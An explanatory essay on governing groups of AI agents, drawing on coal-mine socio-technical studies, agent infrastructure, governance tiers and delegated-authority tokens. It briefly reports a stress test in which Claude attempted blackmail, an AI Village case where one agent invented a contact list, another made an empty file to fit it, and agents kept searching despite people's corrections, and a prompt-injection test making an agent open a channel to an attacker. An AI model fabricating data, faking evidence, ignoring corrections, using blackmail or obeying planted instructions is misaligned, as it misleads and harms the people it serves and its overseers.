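# Governing groups of AI agents: interaction protocols, institutions and law

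## Why governing many agents is partly a social problem

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools to carry out a task. A chatbot replies to its user, whereas an agent can also book a flight or pay an invoice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can work from instructions that leave much unspecified, while ordinary software such as a sorting program needs an exact specification. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent product, with its own user, memory and permissions. Distinguishing instances from the product is useful because one product may serve thousands of principals at once, and two instances of the same agent can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

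A hypothetical grocer lets a purchasing agent buy stock, spending up to €5,000 a week and no more than €1,000 per order. This grant of limited authority is called a delegation. The agent buys from the agents of several suppliers, which the grocer doesn't control. Each supplier has given its agent instructions that the grocer never sees, perhaps to clear old stock first or to hold out for a higher price. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents that have different principals and affect one another, together with the services and people they deal with.

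Some of the order in such a group can come from an interaction protocol, a shared set of rules for which messages agents may exchange, in what sequence and with what effect. For example, a protocol might count a purchase order only if it answers an offer that is still open. Some of the order may have to come from an institution, a lasting set of rules with someone who applies them and consequences for breaking them, such as a court or a trade association that can expel a member. The question is how much order the grocer and the suppliers can get from good agents and good protocols before they also need an institution. People faced a similar question long before software agents existed.

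### What went wrong in the coal mines

"Socio-technical" describes something that depends on both technology and the people, interests and rules around it, so nobody can design one part well without considering the other. The idea comes from a study of British coal mines by Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship there. They published it in 1951 as "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". The newly nationalised industry was buying machines, but productivity was not keeping pace. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that men were leaving the pits in large numbers for factory work, that absenteeism averaged 20% among those who stayed, and that disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

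Under the older "hand-got" method, a small group of miners worked a short stretch of coal face and did the whole job. The group supervised itself and set its own targets, which Trist and Bamforth called responsible autonomy. Coal-cutting machinery then made it practical to work one very long face. Managers split the work into single tasks across three shifts, with one set of men cutting the coal, another shovelling it out and another moving the conveyor forward. They also added a layer of supervisors to coordinate the work. No team could see the whole task any more. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast's guide to Trist and Bamforth's article, lists the results as poor morale, infighting, blame and growing resistance.

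Trist and Bamforth based their account on long interviews with twenty miners and conversations with managers and trainers. They concluded that the longwall method was both a technology and a social structure, and that each affected the other. Later researchers drew from this the principle of joint optimisation, which Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008) describe in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*. Designers should work on the technical and social sides together, because improving the technical side alone tends to multiply unplanned interactions, including some that damage performance.

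In the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, Bamforth had found miners working at a higher level of mechanisation in largely self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts. Absenteeism there was low and productivity high, so the failure described above is not a case against machines. According to Trist, the regional board of the National Coal Board, which was tightening managerial control at the time, objected to any mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 article. The field's founding study therefore omits the working alternative to the failure it describes.

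In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised account of research from 1963, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall teams that worked the same seam in neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. In one team, 38 men were divided into 14 groups, each with its own task and pay sheet. Cutters earned by the yard and left awkward coal for the shovellers to dig out. The shovellers concentrated on tonnage and set the roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move them. Work that one group had made for another took up a quarter of all time at the face. Management paid for this extra work too, so nobody objected to it. In the other team, 41 men shared a single pay sheet and rotated through the tasks, and they lost well under 1% of their time to such work. They missed 8.2% of possible shifts, against 20.0% in the divided team. After an allowance for its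 poorer haulage, the divided team reached 78% of its estimated potential output, while the team with the shared pay sheet reached 95%.

Trist and colleagues concede that one pair of coal faces can show the direction of an effect but not its size. The wider literature also calls for caution, because a review of 134 socio-technical studies, cited by Walker and colleagues, warned that experimenters had reported almost exclusively on successful projects. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray found that group working in British mines outlasted several changes of payment system and new technologies, and ended only when full automation arrived with surveillance that made the work visible. Mechanisation therefore did not have to break up the groups, and much depended on the rules that managers attached to it.

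For agents, the useful part of this history is the made work, which can arise even if software has no morale. Each cutter did what the pay sheet rewarded, and another shift bore the loss. A supplier's agent instructed to maximise sales could pass costs on to the grocer in the same way without malfunctioning. A major difference is that the mine had a single employer who could rewrite the pay sheets, while the grocer and the suppliers may share no authority beyond the general law, or not even that if they trade across borders. The least common authority that binds two interacting agents is their governance tier, and in many dealings between agents it will provide little governance.

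### Building the road as well as training the driver

Most research on making AI safe tries to change the AI system itself, through training, prompting or filtering training data. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and argue that they are not enough on their own. They propose adding agent infrastructure, which consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare this to traffic safety, which relies on traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras as well as driver training. Training alone is not enough because even two excellent drivers who reach a crossing at the same time need some way to tell who goes first.

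The proposal sorts infrastructure by three functions.

| Function | Kinds of infrastructure | In the grocer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tying actions and information to an agent, its user or someone else | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | A supplier checks which business stands behind an order |
| Interaction: shaping how agents deal with others | Separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers that let a person step in, communication protocols, commitment devices such as escrow | The grocer approves an unusual order before it goes out |
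| Response: detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting, rollbacks that undo an action | A supplier reverses a duplicate order |

Some of these tools are useful even if only one party adopts them. The grocer could add an approval step and benefit at once, but an agent ID is useless until suppliers recognise it. Widespread infrastructure also lets people influence agents they do not control. For example, buyers could set their agents to refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certain safeguard, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. An unsafe agent would then have fewer chances to do harm, and its developer would have a reason to add the safeguard.

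The traffic analogy also has a third layer, which is institutions. A speed camera only takes photographs, while a legislature sets the limit, a registry links the number plate to an owner, and a court can enforce the fine. Chan and colleagues leave laws and regulatory action outside their definition of infrastructure, which they describe as "a platform for policies and norms" rather than a complete solution. Three arguments, not equally strong, suggest that the platform will not be enough without institutions on top of it.

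### Someone has to answer for a promise

Suppose a supplier's agent accepts the grocer's order for €900 of tomatoes, to be delivered on Friday. The protocol transmits the acceptance correctly, with a digital signature and a time stamp, but no tomatoes arrive on Friday. The record proves that an agent made the promise, but it does not return the money or make up for a weekend's lost sales. The grocer cannot sue the agent, because agents are not legal entities.

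Better training does not close this gap. Alignment techniques are meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend. The Centre for the Governance of AI's abstract of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that they do not assure the other side that any human will answer for an illegal act that a user orders. Knowing who the principal is does not help enough either. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or organisation, but Chan and colleagues accept that it leaves open how to divide the liability. The supplier may blame the developer of its agent, and the developer may blame the way the supplier set it up.

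Engineers can fairly reply that some promises can be enforced automatically. An escrow service can hold the grocer's €900 until the delivery arrives. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically when its conditions hold, can do much the same without a middleman. Nobody then has to sue over the price. But a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for any fact about the physical world. A sensor can register that a crate arrived, but the two sides would dispute whether the tomatoes were fit to sell, and somebody has to judge that. Escrow also covers only the sum held, so it can't compensate for the lost weekend.

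The argument is therefore sound for physical goods, and for losses larger than the amount the parties have locked up. It is much weaker for small digital purchases that software can check. For example, a buyer of code can run it before releasing the payment.

### The parties want different rules

The grocer would like an agent that can ignore promotions, but a marketplace that depends on advertising revenue would like a protocol that makes them hard to ignore. Chan and colleagues expect some firms to build protocols with such interests in mind. The grocer would also like to cancel orders freely, while a supplier who cannot predict cancellations cannot plan deliveries. Suppliers may want to know exactly who is buying, but many people, including whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dominant platform may prefer that traders be unable to take their reputations elsewhere, just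 as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

Nobody in these disputes has made a technical mistake. Engineers can build the protocol with or without easy cancellation, and although more engineering adds further options, people still have to choose among them.

Two agents can often settle their own terms. Chan and colleagues describe work by Marro and others in which agents first negotiate in ordinary language and then agree on a more efficient format for the rest of the exchange. This works for matters that affect only those two agents. It helps less when a small supplier faces large buyers who all use one protocol, because the supplier would lose their business by leaving it, and a better protocol brings benefits only once enough others have switched too.

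A bad choice can last a long time under these conditions. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, does not check whether a network has the route it announces. In 2008 an internet provider in Pakistan tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

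So someone will end up choosing the common rules, even if only by having the largest network. That could be a government, a standards body, an association of buyers, or a single firm whose customers can leave. The disagreement shows that the choice is political, but it does not settle who should make it.

### Failures between agents that work as designed

Forty grocers each buy €400 of lettuce a week from the same wholesaler, €16,000 in all, and the wholesaler has €20,000 of lettuce in stock. After a report of frost, each grocer's agent, instructed to avoid empty shelves, doubles its order to €800, which raises total demand to €32,000. If the wholesaler's agent fills orders as they arrive, 25 grocers get twice their usual amount and 15 get nothing, although the stock would have covered everyone's usual order. An inspection of any one grocer's agent would find nothing wrong, because each followed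 its instructions and kept its order below the €1,000 limit.

Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in a 2025 essay for the institute that harmful behaviour can arise among interacting agents even if each one is aligned. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms were one cause of a fifteen-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash is good evidence that automated traders can amplify one another's moves, but weaker evidence about agents built on language models, which do not follow fixed trading rules.

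The rest of the essay's support is mixed. The essay cites an experiment in which populations of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination. This shows group behaviour that nobody programmed, though a convention need not harm anyone. The essay also cites stress tests in which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail, but these show one agent's conduct, not interaction between agents. Its scenarios of laboratory agents releasing a pathogen and cyber agents escalating a conflict are hypothetical.

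Trouble of this kind doesn't always need an institution. In the lettuce case, the wholesaler can fix it alone by capping each of the forty grocers at €500 until the scare passes, since the caps add up to exactly the stock. A fix is harder when the grocers spread their orders over several wholesalers, each of whom sees a modest rise and none of whom sees the total. The wholesalers then have to share information or follow a common rationing rule, and the grocers who lose by the rule will want to know who made it. The case for an institution is strongest where no single party can see the whole, as with the men on the divided longwall.

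### The case for doing without new institutions

A sceptic can accept a good deal of this and still think that better agents, sound engineering and existing law will suffice.

Chan and colleagues note a proposal to train agents themselves to follow the law. If developers managed it, many of the wrongs that courts and regulators correct would not happen. The supplier's agent would not have promised tomatoes that the supplier did not have. A developer can also make this improvement in every instance of a product at once, which no inspectorate could match.

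Markets already supply much of the engineering needed around agents. Private companies run escrow services, and developers have a commercial reason to build oversight layers because they make agents more usable. Platforms gain when customers know that a real person is responsible for a service. The grocer and the suppliers are businesses with addresses and bank accounts, and their banks have already had to check who they are. If the purchasing agent orders ten crates too many, the legal dispute is much the same as if a careless clerk had made the mistake.

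New institutions cost money and can go wrong. TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research by Benjamin Edelman suggesting that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate that is easy to get attracts the sites that most need to look respectable. Generous remedies can also cause problems, because if a rollback service reverses every mistaken order, the grocer has less reason to watch the agent.

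The history of the coal mines also supports the sceptic's case. Miners worked out the Haighmoor arrangement with their union's support, but the regional board above them stopped the research into it. In another coalfield, Trist judged two levels of administration unnecessary, and the industry eventually removed them. Anyone who proposes a new authority over agents should have to explain why it would behave better than the Coal Board.

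The sceptic is probably right about the grocer's everyday trade, because known firms that deal with each other every week for modest sums can rely on contract law and on the wish to keep a customer. But existing law is itself an institution, so the sceptic has already granted that technology alone is not enough and disputes only whether anyone needs to build more institutions. Loyal agents would not solve every problem either. An agent perfectly aligned with a supplier still bargains against the grocer, and no agent in the lettuce shortage was disloyal or broke the law. The sceptic's position is weakest among strangers and in markets where losses build up unnoticed.

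### Evidence that would decide between them

Trist and colleagues held the seam and the machinery nearly constant and compared two ways of organising the miners. Researchers could run a similar test in a simulated market, first changing the rules while keeping the same agents, then substituting better agents while keeping the rules fixed. If better agents alone prevented the shortage, the result would support the sceptic, whereas a shortage that persisted until somebody introduced a ration would strengthen the case for shared rules. The agents would have to come from different developers, because a market of identical agents could hide the problem or exaggerate it. In 2025 the SIPRI researchers reported that no framework required or enabled laboratories to test their agents together, and they proposed neutral environments for such tests.

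Records of real disputes would show whether existing law reaches these transactions in practice, particularly if they compare the cost of a claim with the value of the order. Orders are capped at €1,000, so a claim that costs €1,500 to bring is worth nothing to the grocer, however clear the legal right. Cheap and frequent recoveries would support the sceptic's view. If most of those who lose money absorb the loss, there is a case for a faster tribunal or a lighter sanction, meaning a penalty that someone imposes on an agent or its principal for breaking a rule.

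Researchers should test each new institution. Edelman compared certified websites with uncertified ones, and they could compare agents the same way. If certified agents are no more likely to deliver than uncertified ones, the grocer would do better to ignore the certification and keep a short list of suppliers who have delivered before.

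## Mapping whose rules bind each agent

The grocer can lower its own agent's spending limit in a minute, but it can't do the same to a supplier's agent, and may not even know that one exists. Before choosing safeguards, it needs to map which agents affect its business and who has authority over each point of contact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for drawing this map. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the paper for the Australian government.

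### Listing the agents and the channels between them

The list covers the grocer's own agents first, then those of suppliers, customers and anyone else it deals with. Each running instance gets its own line, even if several are copies of one product. The company that hosts the grocer's AI model does not count as a second agent, since Reid and colleagues treat the host and the grocer as jointly running a single agent. The grocer should still note the model and the host beside each agent, because a fault in either can affect every agent that depends on it.

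The grocer next maps the channels, meaning anything through which one agent can change what another does or knows. Messages are the obvious example, but a shared file, a calendar or a market price can also be a channel. For each one, the grocer asks who can change its rules and who can close it.

Mapping rules by channel is more manageable than mapping them by pair of agents. A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, which is too many to check one at a time. But if all 100 agents trade through one marketplace, a single line on the map covers that trade and shows the operator whose rules they have all accepted.

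The answers place each dealing in one of three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs both agents. Under federated governance, the agents belong to different organisations that have accepted common rules, which they may have written together or taken from a platform. In an open environment, no shared framework covers the two. The grocer's map might begin like this:

| Channel | Who can change its rules | Tier |
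|---|---|---|
| Stock list that the purchasing agent shares with the grocer's bookkeeping agent | The grocer | Singular |
| Orders to a dairy's agent under a yearly supply contract | The grocer and the dairy, by agreement | Federated |
| Offers from sellers' agents on a wholesale marketplace | The marketplace operator | Federated |
| Messages from an unknown seller's agent on the open web | Nobody with authority over both | Open |

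The same purchasing agent appears in every row, so the tier describes a dealing rather than an agent. The tier depends on where the grocer decides to send its agent, regardless of how capable the agent is.

### What the grocer gives up from tier to tier

Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and on whose behalf it acted. Authorisation means ensuring each agent acts only with its principal's permission. Oversight keeps the agents' activity visible to people who can intervene, and evaluation tests whether the agents are fit for the job, both individually and together.

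Inside the shop, the grocer can do all four. Suppose the bookkeeping agent records a milk delivery wrongly and the purchasing agent then orders too much. The grocer can read both logs, change either agent's permissions, stop them both and rerun the week as a test. Trust here rests on provenance: the grocer installed the agents and so knows where each came from. But having the authority does not guarantee that the controls work. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported survey results for the technology news site VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not halt a runaway agent's spending in real time. The median enterprise ran three separate platforms for coordinating its agents.

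On the marketplace, the grocer's trust in a seller depends on the operator and on the terms that every seller has accepted. The grocer can no longer read the seller's logs, so after a wrong delivery each side may have only part of the record. It also can't test the seller's agent before dealing with it, and because it sees only its own orders, it can't detect a surge building across all buyers. The operator could fill these gaps with a shared log, joint tests and market-wide monitoring, but a small grocer has little power to insist on them.

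Mistakes about authority also become harder to undo. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company gives its purchasing agent a limit of $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could reverse a deal between two departments of one company, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent commits would have prevented the error, and the buyer can add that check in any tier without asking anyone.

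Now suppose an unknown seller's agent on the open web offers olive oil at half the usual price. No operator can suspend this seller or hear a complaint. The grocer may not know who runs the agent, and a few honest deliveries prove little, since a cheat can behave well until a large order arrives. The grocer therefore has to base its trust on something it can verify. When it can verify nothing, Reid and colleagues advise the grocer to assume the other side may be hostile.

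The grocer still controls its own agent, and the agent's limits cap losses from bad purchases at €5,000 a week. The grocer could narrow the agent's role further by letting it collect quotes from strangers but never pay them. Or it could join voluntary standards for identity and reputation under several independent bodies, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. They judge the infrastructure for this largely immature, so the narrower role seems better for a small shop.

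The grocer should add a column to its map for the court or regulator that could hear a dispute, which the tiers leave out. Reid and colleagues leave the general law to legal scholars, so an unknown seller in the next town and one on another continent both fall into the open tier. The extra column would separate them, because the grocer could take the nearby seller to a local court if it can identify the seller.

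### How often agents met in 2026

Most businesses would have had little to put on this map in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was "rare". Companies had several agents but were not building systems that connected them. Staff used some for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the result. Public-facing agents mostly processed documents or answered queries within strict limits. When companies chained agents together, one agent usually handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception, because they start several worker agents in parallel.

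These consultations are weak evidence of how common anything is. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for them but don't say how many companies or systems they based the word "rare" on. People can also report only the connections they know about, so the finding applies to deliberate coordination, and accidental contact could be more common.

An independent study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that 92.5% of 67 agents in use or on trial mainly served people rather than other software. In 68% of the systems surveyed, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks between April and November 2025, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

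Large companies have since expanded their use of agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion that were scaling up agents in some part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at about 22%. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to a summary in the trade publication IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Only 3% of all respondents were scaling agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in IT. These figures don't measure how often one organisation's agents interacted with another's.

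Confidence in AI agents has not risen steadily either. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of these organisations that let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered.

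The grocer in the example is well ahead of most wholesalers and retailers in its use of agents. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), all of the wholesale firms and 90% of the retailers limited their agents to looking things up. Walmart is one exception. Reid and colleagues note that Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set bounds, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

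### Links that nobody drew

The easiest channels to miss are those that carry no messages, such as shared files, because a map of who messages whom leaves them out. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 four of the agents were organising an event, and one of them, running on OpenAI's o3 model, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

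A milder version occurs in ordinary offices. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a field study of a workplace agent, describes how the agent cluttered shared documents and chat spaces and left people to fix its mistakes. If a second agent reads those documents, the clutter becomes a communication channel between the two agents.

A market can connect agents in the same way. In the lettuce shortage, the forty grocers' agents form 780 possible pairs. No pair needs to exchange a message, and only the wholesaler's stock connects them. So the grocer should list everything its agent can read or alter, then identify who else can read or alter the same things.

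New channels can also open after the grocer has finished the map. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw set up a new Telegram connection and accept messages from the attacker's bot. A seller's agent could similarly invite the grocer's agent to a private chat where the marketplace's rules no longer apply. The grocer can guard against this by listing the services its agent may contact and blocking the rest.

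### When many agents share one flaw

Two agents that never affect each other can still fail together if they run on the same model. Suppose 100 grocers each have a purchasing agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, which makes one failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), summed from k = 10 to 100, ≈ 0.000000076

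or about once in 13 million days. C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents fail. Now suppose that one flaw in a shared model causes every failure. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, but all 100 fail together, once in a hundred days. A day with ten or more failures has become about 130,000 times as likely.

The shared flaw is also harder to detect in advance, because 99% of days pass without any failure and a short trial could easily make the agents look perfect. If failures were independent, at least one agent would fail on 63% of days, and people would get regular practice at handling small faults.

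Real agents fall between these extremes, but even a small overlap in the causes of their failures makes it much more likely that they all fail at once. If the common flaw causes only a tenth of each agent's failures, all 100 still fail together about once in a thousand days.

Some sharing is likely. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one developer could affect many products at once. Choosing a different developer only partly helps. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the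 questions offered few possible answers. The imaginary list also spread among the AI Village agents even though they came from different developers.

Shared models also weaken second opinions. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues that agreement among agents is weaker evidence than we think when they are in effect one agent under different labels. If three agents running on the same model all judge a new supplier reliable, the grocer does not have three independent checks.

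If a fault appears, changing models may be slow. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had replaced the model in a working system, 70% said the switch took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. The grocer cannot leave its shelves empty that long. It could test a second model in advance, but the cheapest fallback is probably an employee who can phone in the orders.

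This part of the map will have gaps. The grocer knows which model its own agent uses, and a marketplace could require sellers to disclose theirs, but on the open web the grocer has no reliable way to check which model another agent uses. When it doesn't know, it should allow for the possibility that the other agent has the same flaw as its own.

### Customers who turn out to be agents

Suppose the grocer also has a web shop, with an assistant built to answer people's questions. Reid and colleagues warn against placing such an assistant in the singular tier because the grocer's own agent is the only one in sight. Once a customer sends an agent to ask about delivery times, the grocer is dealing with an agent it does not govern. The interaction is federated if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to keep to the shop's terms, and open otherwise. Suppliers can cause the same change.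 If the dairy replaces its order clerk with an agent, the grocer's map is out of date even though the grocer has changed nothing.

The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were starting to see consumers' agents arrive as "users" of services meant for people. The grocer can't rely on these agents to identify themselves as AI. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses this by default. Missing documentation doesn't prove that an agent hides what it is, but six of the 30 did look to websites much like an ordinary person's browser. A separate entrance for agents would not solve the problem, because an undeclared agent could still use the one for people.

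The grocer should therefore test its assistant against agents as well as people, because the two can exploit different weaknesses. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants a discount once in every 500 requests. If each request is an independent try, a person who asks twice has about a 0.4% chance of getting the discount, while an agent that asks 1,000 times overnight has an 86% chance of getting it at least once.

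## Identifying agents and limiting their authority

Suppose a fruit supplier receives an order for lemons from an unfamiliar agent. Before shipping, the supplier wants to know which business will pay, and whether that business allowed the agent to buy these lemons at this price. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. Authentication confirms who someone is, and authorisation settles what they may do. A supplier that checks only identity may correctly identify a grocer's agent and still ship €3,000 of lemons that the agent had no permission to buy. The paper also calls for auditability, so that either side can check later that nobody has altered the record.

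### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

Chan and colleagues divide identity binding into confirming who the principal is, which the grocer's bank has already done, and linking that identity to the agent. Linking is harder because anyone can remove or copy a name attached to a message as plain data. A digital signature is more secure. The grocer's agent holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign each order, and the supplier checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes a signed order from 10 crates to 100, the check fails. A valid signature proves that the signer had the key, but a thief who copied the key could also produce one.

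Many login systems link an agent only to an account name. This is enough for a website to ban the account, but not for a supplier to know whom to bill.

An agent ID identifies one running instance, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft. If one shop's copy of a purchasing agent starts sending nonsense, a supplier can block that copy and keep serving other shops that use the same product. An agent could also divide a harmful task among sub-agents so that each part looks harmless, and an ID that links the sub-agents to their parent could help investigators connect the parts. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they change and several users can share one.

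An ID can also include certificates, in which somebody vouches for claims about the instance. A certificate might cover which tools the agent can use, how often a person reviews its actions, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate should include only what somebody can feasibly find out, which rules out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Certificates also go out of date. An agent that an auditor examined in March may have new tools by June, so the auditor needs a way to withdraw the certificate, and the supplier needs to be able to tell that it has been withdrawn.

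### How the grocer passes on its authority

South and colleagues build on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an app limited access to an account, for example to read a calendar, without handing over the password. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm the user's identity through a provider such as Google. Both rely on tokens, small digital files that software can check, and the proposal uses three of them.

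| Token | What it establishes | In the grocer's case |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Who the principal is | The identity provider confirms the grocer's account |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and perhaps what it can and can't do | The purchasing agent's identifier and description |
| Delegation token | That this principal lets this agent do certain things | Stock only, €1,000 per order, €5,000 a week |

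The grocer signs the delegation token, which contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short code computed from the original that changes if anyone alters the original, so a thief can't transfer the grocer's permission to a different agent. The delegation token also has an expiry time and can include an address where suppliers check whether the grocer has cancelled it.

The grocer could instead type its card number and a spending limit into the agent's instructions. But the limit would then hold only as long as the agent obeyed it, and the supplier would never see it. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can and gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without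 the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the credentials had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested that a person review the case.

Limits also have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. An instruction such as "buy citrus" has to be turned into a list of product codes. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the list, the user correct it, and conventional software enforce it. An attacker who persuaded the agent to order whisky would still fail, because whisky isn't on the list.

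### Following €800 of citrus money

Now the purchasing agent asks a sub-agent to buy citrus, and nothing else, for at most €800 in total. The credentials could work like this:

1. The grocer signs in with its identity provider, registers the purchasing agent and signs its delegation token, which allows the agent to pass on part of its authority.
2. At 9:00 the purchasing agent signs a narrower credential for the sub-agent, covering citrus product codes and €800, valid until 9:15. This credential refers back to the grocer's token.
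3. The sub-agent signs an order with its own key and sends it to a supplier with both credentials.
4. The supplier checks the signatures and expiry times, confirms that the sub-agent's limits fit inside the grocer's, and compares the order with both.

The largest order the sub-agent may place is

min(€1,000, €800 − C, €5,000 − W)

where C is what it has already spent, and W is what the purchasing agent and all its sub-agents have spent this week. If C is zero and W is €3,000, the answer is €800. A €1,200 order therefore fails twice, because it exceeds both the sub-agent's budget and the grocer's limit per order. A faulty purchasing agent could not rescue it by writing a larger budget into the sub-agent's credential, since the supplier would still find the €1,000 limit in the grocer's token.

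The sub-agent could try to get around this by ordering €600 of oranges from one supplier and €600 of lemons from another at the same moment. Each supplier sees a valid credential and an order within its limits but cannot see C or W, so both accept and the sub-agent spends €1,200. Preventing this requires somebody to keep a running total, which better signatures would not provide.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that does this. Before each transaction, the system reserves the amount against both the single-transaction limit and the overall limit, then issues a credential that works only once. The reservation is atomic, so the system checks the balance and deducts from it in one step. Two simultaneous requests for €600 therefore can't both draw on the same €800, and the second supplier never receives a usable credential. But nobody can order anything while the system is offline.

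Authority is harder to limit in longer chains of delegation. NHI Mgmt Group, which covers identity management for software, warns that OAuth's usual pattern for one party acting on another's behalf doesn't fully settle what happens when the second agent calls a third. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate its limits. If the citrus sub-agent belonged to an outside buying service, it might reply, "oranges, lemons, limes and grapefruit, €800 in total", and the grocer or its purchasing agent would approve this before the sub-agent started shopping. The exchange would also leave a record of how each agent understood the job.

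### What a 15-minute lifetime buys

At 9:04 the grocer notices something odd and cancels the sub-agent's authority. If suppliers check only signatures and expiry times, they will keep accepting its credential for another 11 minutes, until 9:15. The delay is just under 15 minutes at worst, and averages seven and a half if the grocer is equally likely to cancel at any moment. With a credential that lasted a day, the average would be 12 hours. The grocer must also stop the purchasing agent from issuing a replacement, or the cancellation will last only until the next renewal. Expiry also doesn't undo an order that a supplier accepted at 9:03.

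A short lifetime limits how long things can go wrong, but not how much they cost. Without a running total, ten suppliers could each accept an €800 order in those 11 minutes, for a total of €8,000, which is more than the grocer's entire weekly budget. Keeping a running total limits the grocer's loss to €800.

Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. An agent that runs all day needs 96 credentials at 15 minutes each, and a 20-minute fault at the issuer would leave every agent without a valid one. Suppliers could instead check the cancellation address before each order. Cancellation would then take effect almost immediately, but whoever runs the address would learn when and where the grocer shops. For small orders, a 15-minute credential with a running total seems good enough, and a supplier could also check the address for large ones.

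Renewal also makes an agent pick up its current limits during a long negotiation, which would have prevented the mistake with the outdated $20,000 limit.

### What NIST has worked on

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The February draft contains more questions than answers, including whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how it can grant "least privilege", meaning only the permissions an agent needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. The grocer might give its citrus sub-agent an identity that expires after its task, and its purchasing agent a lasting one because suppliers need to recognise that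 agent from week to week.

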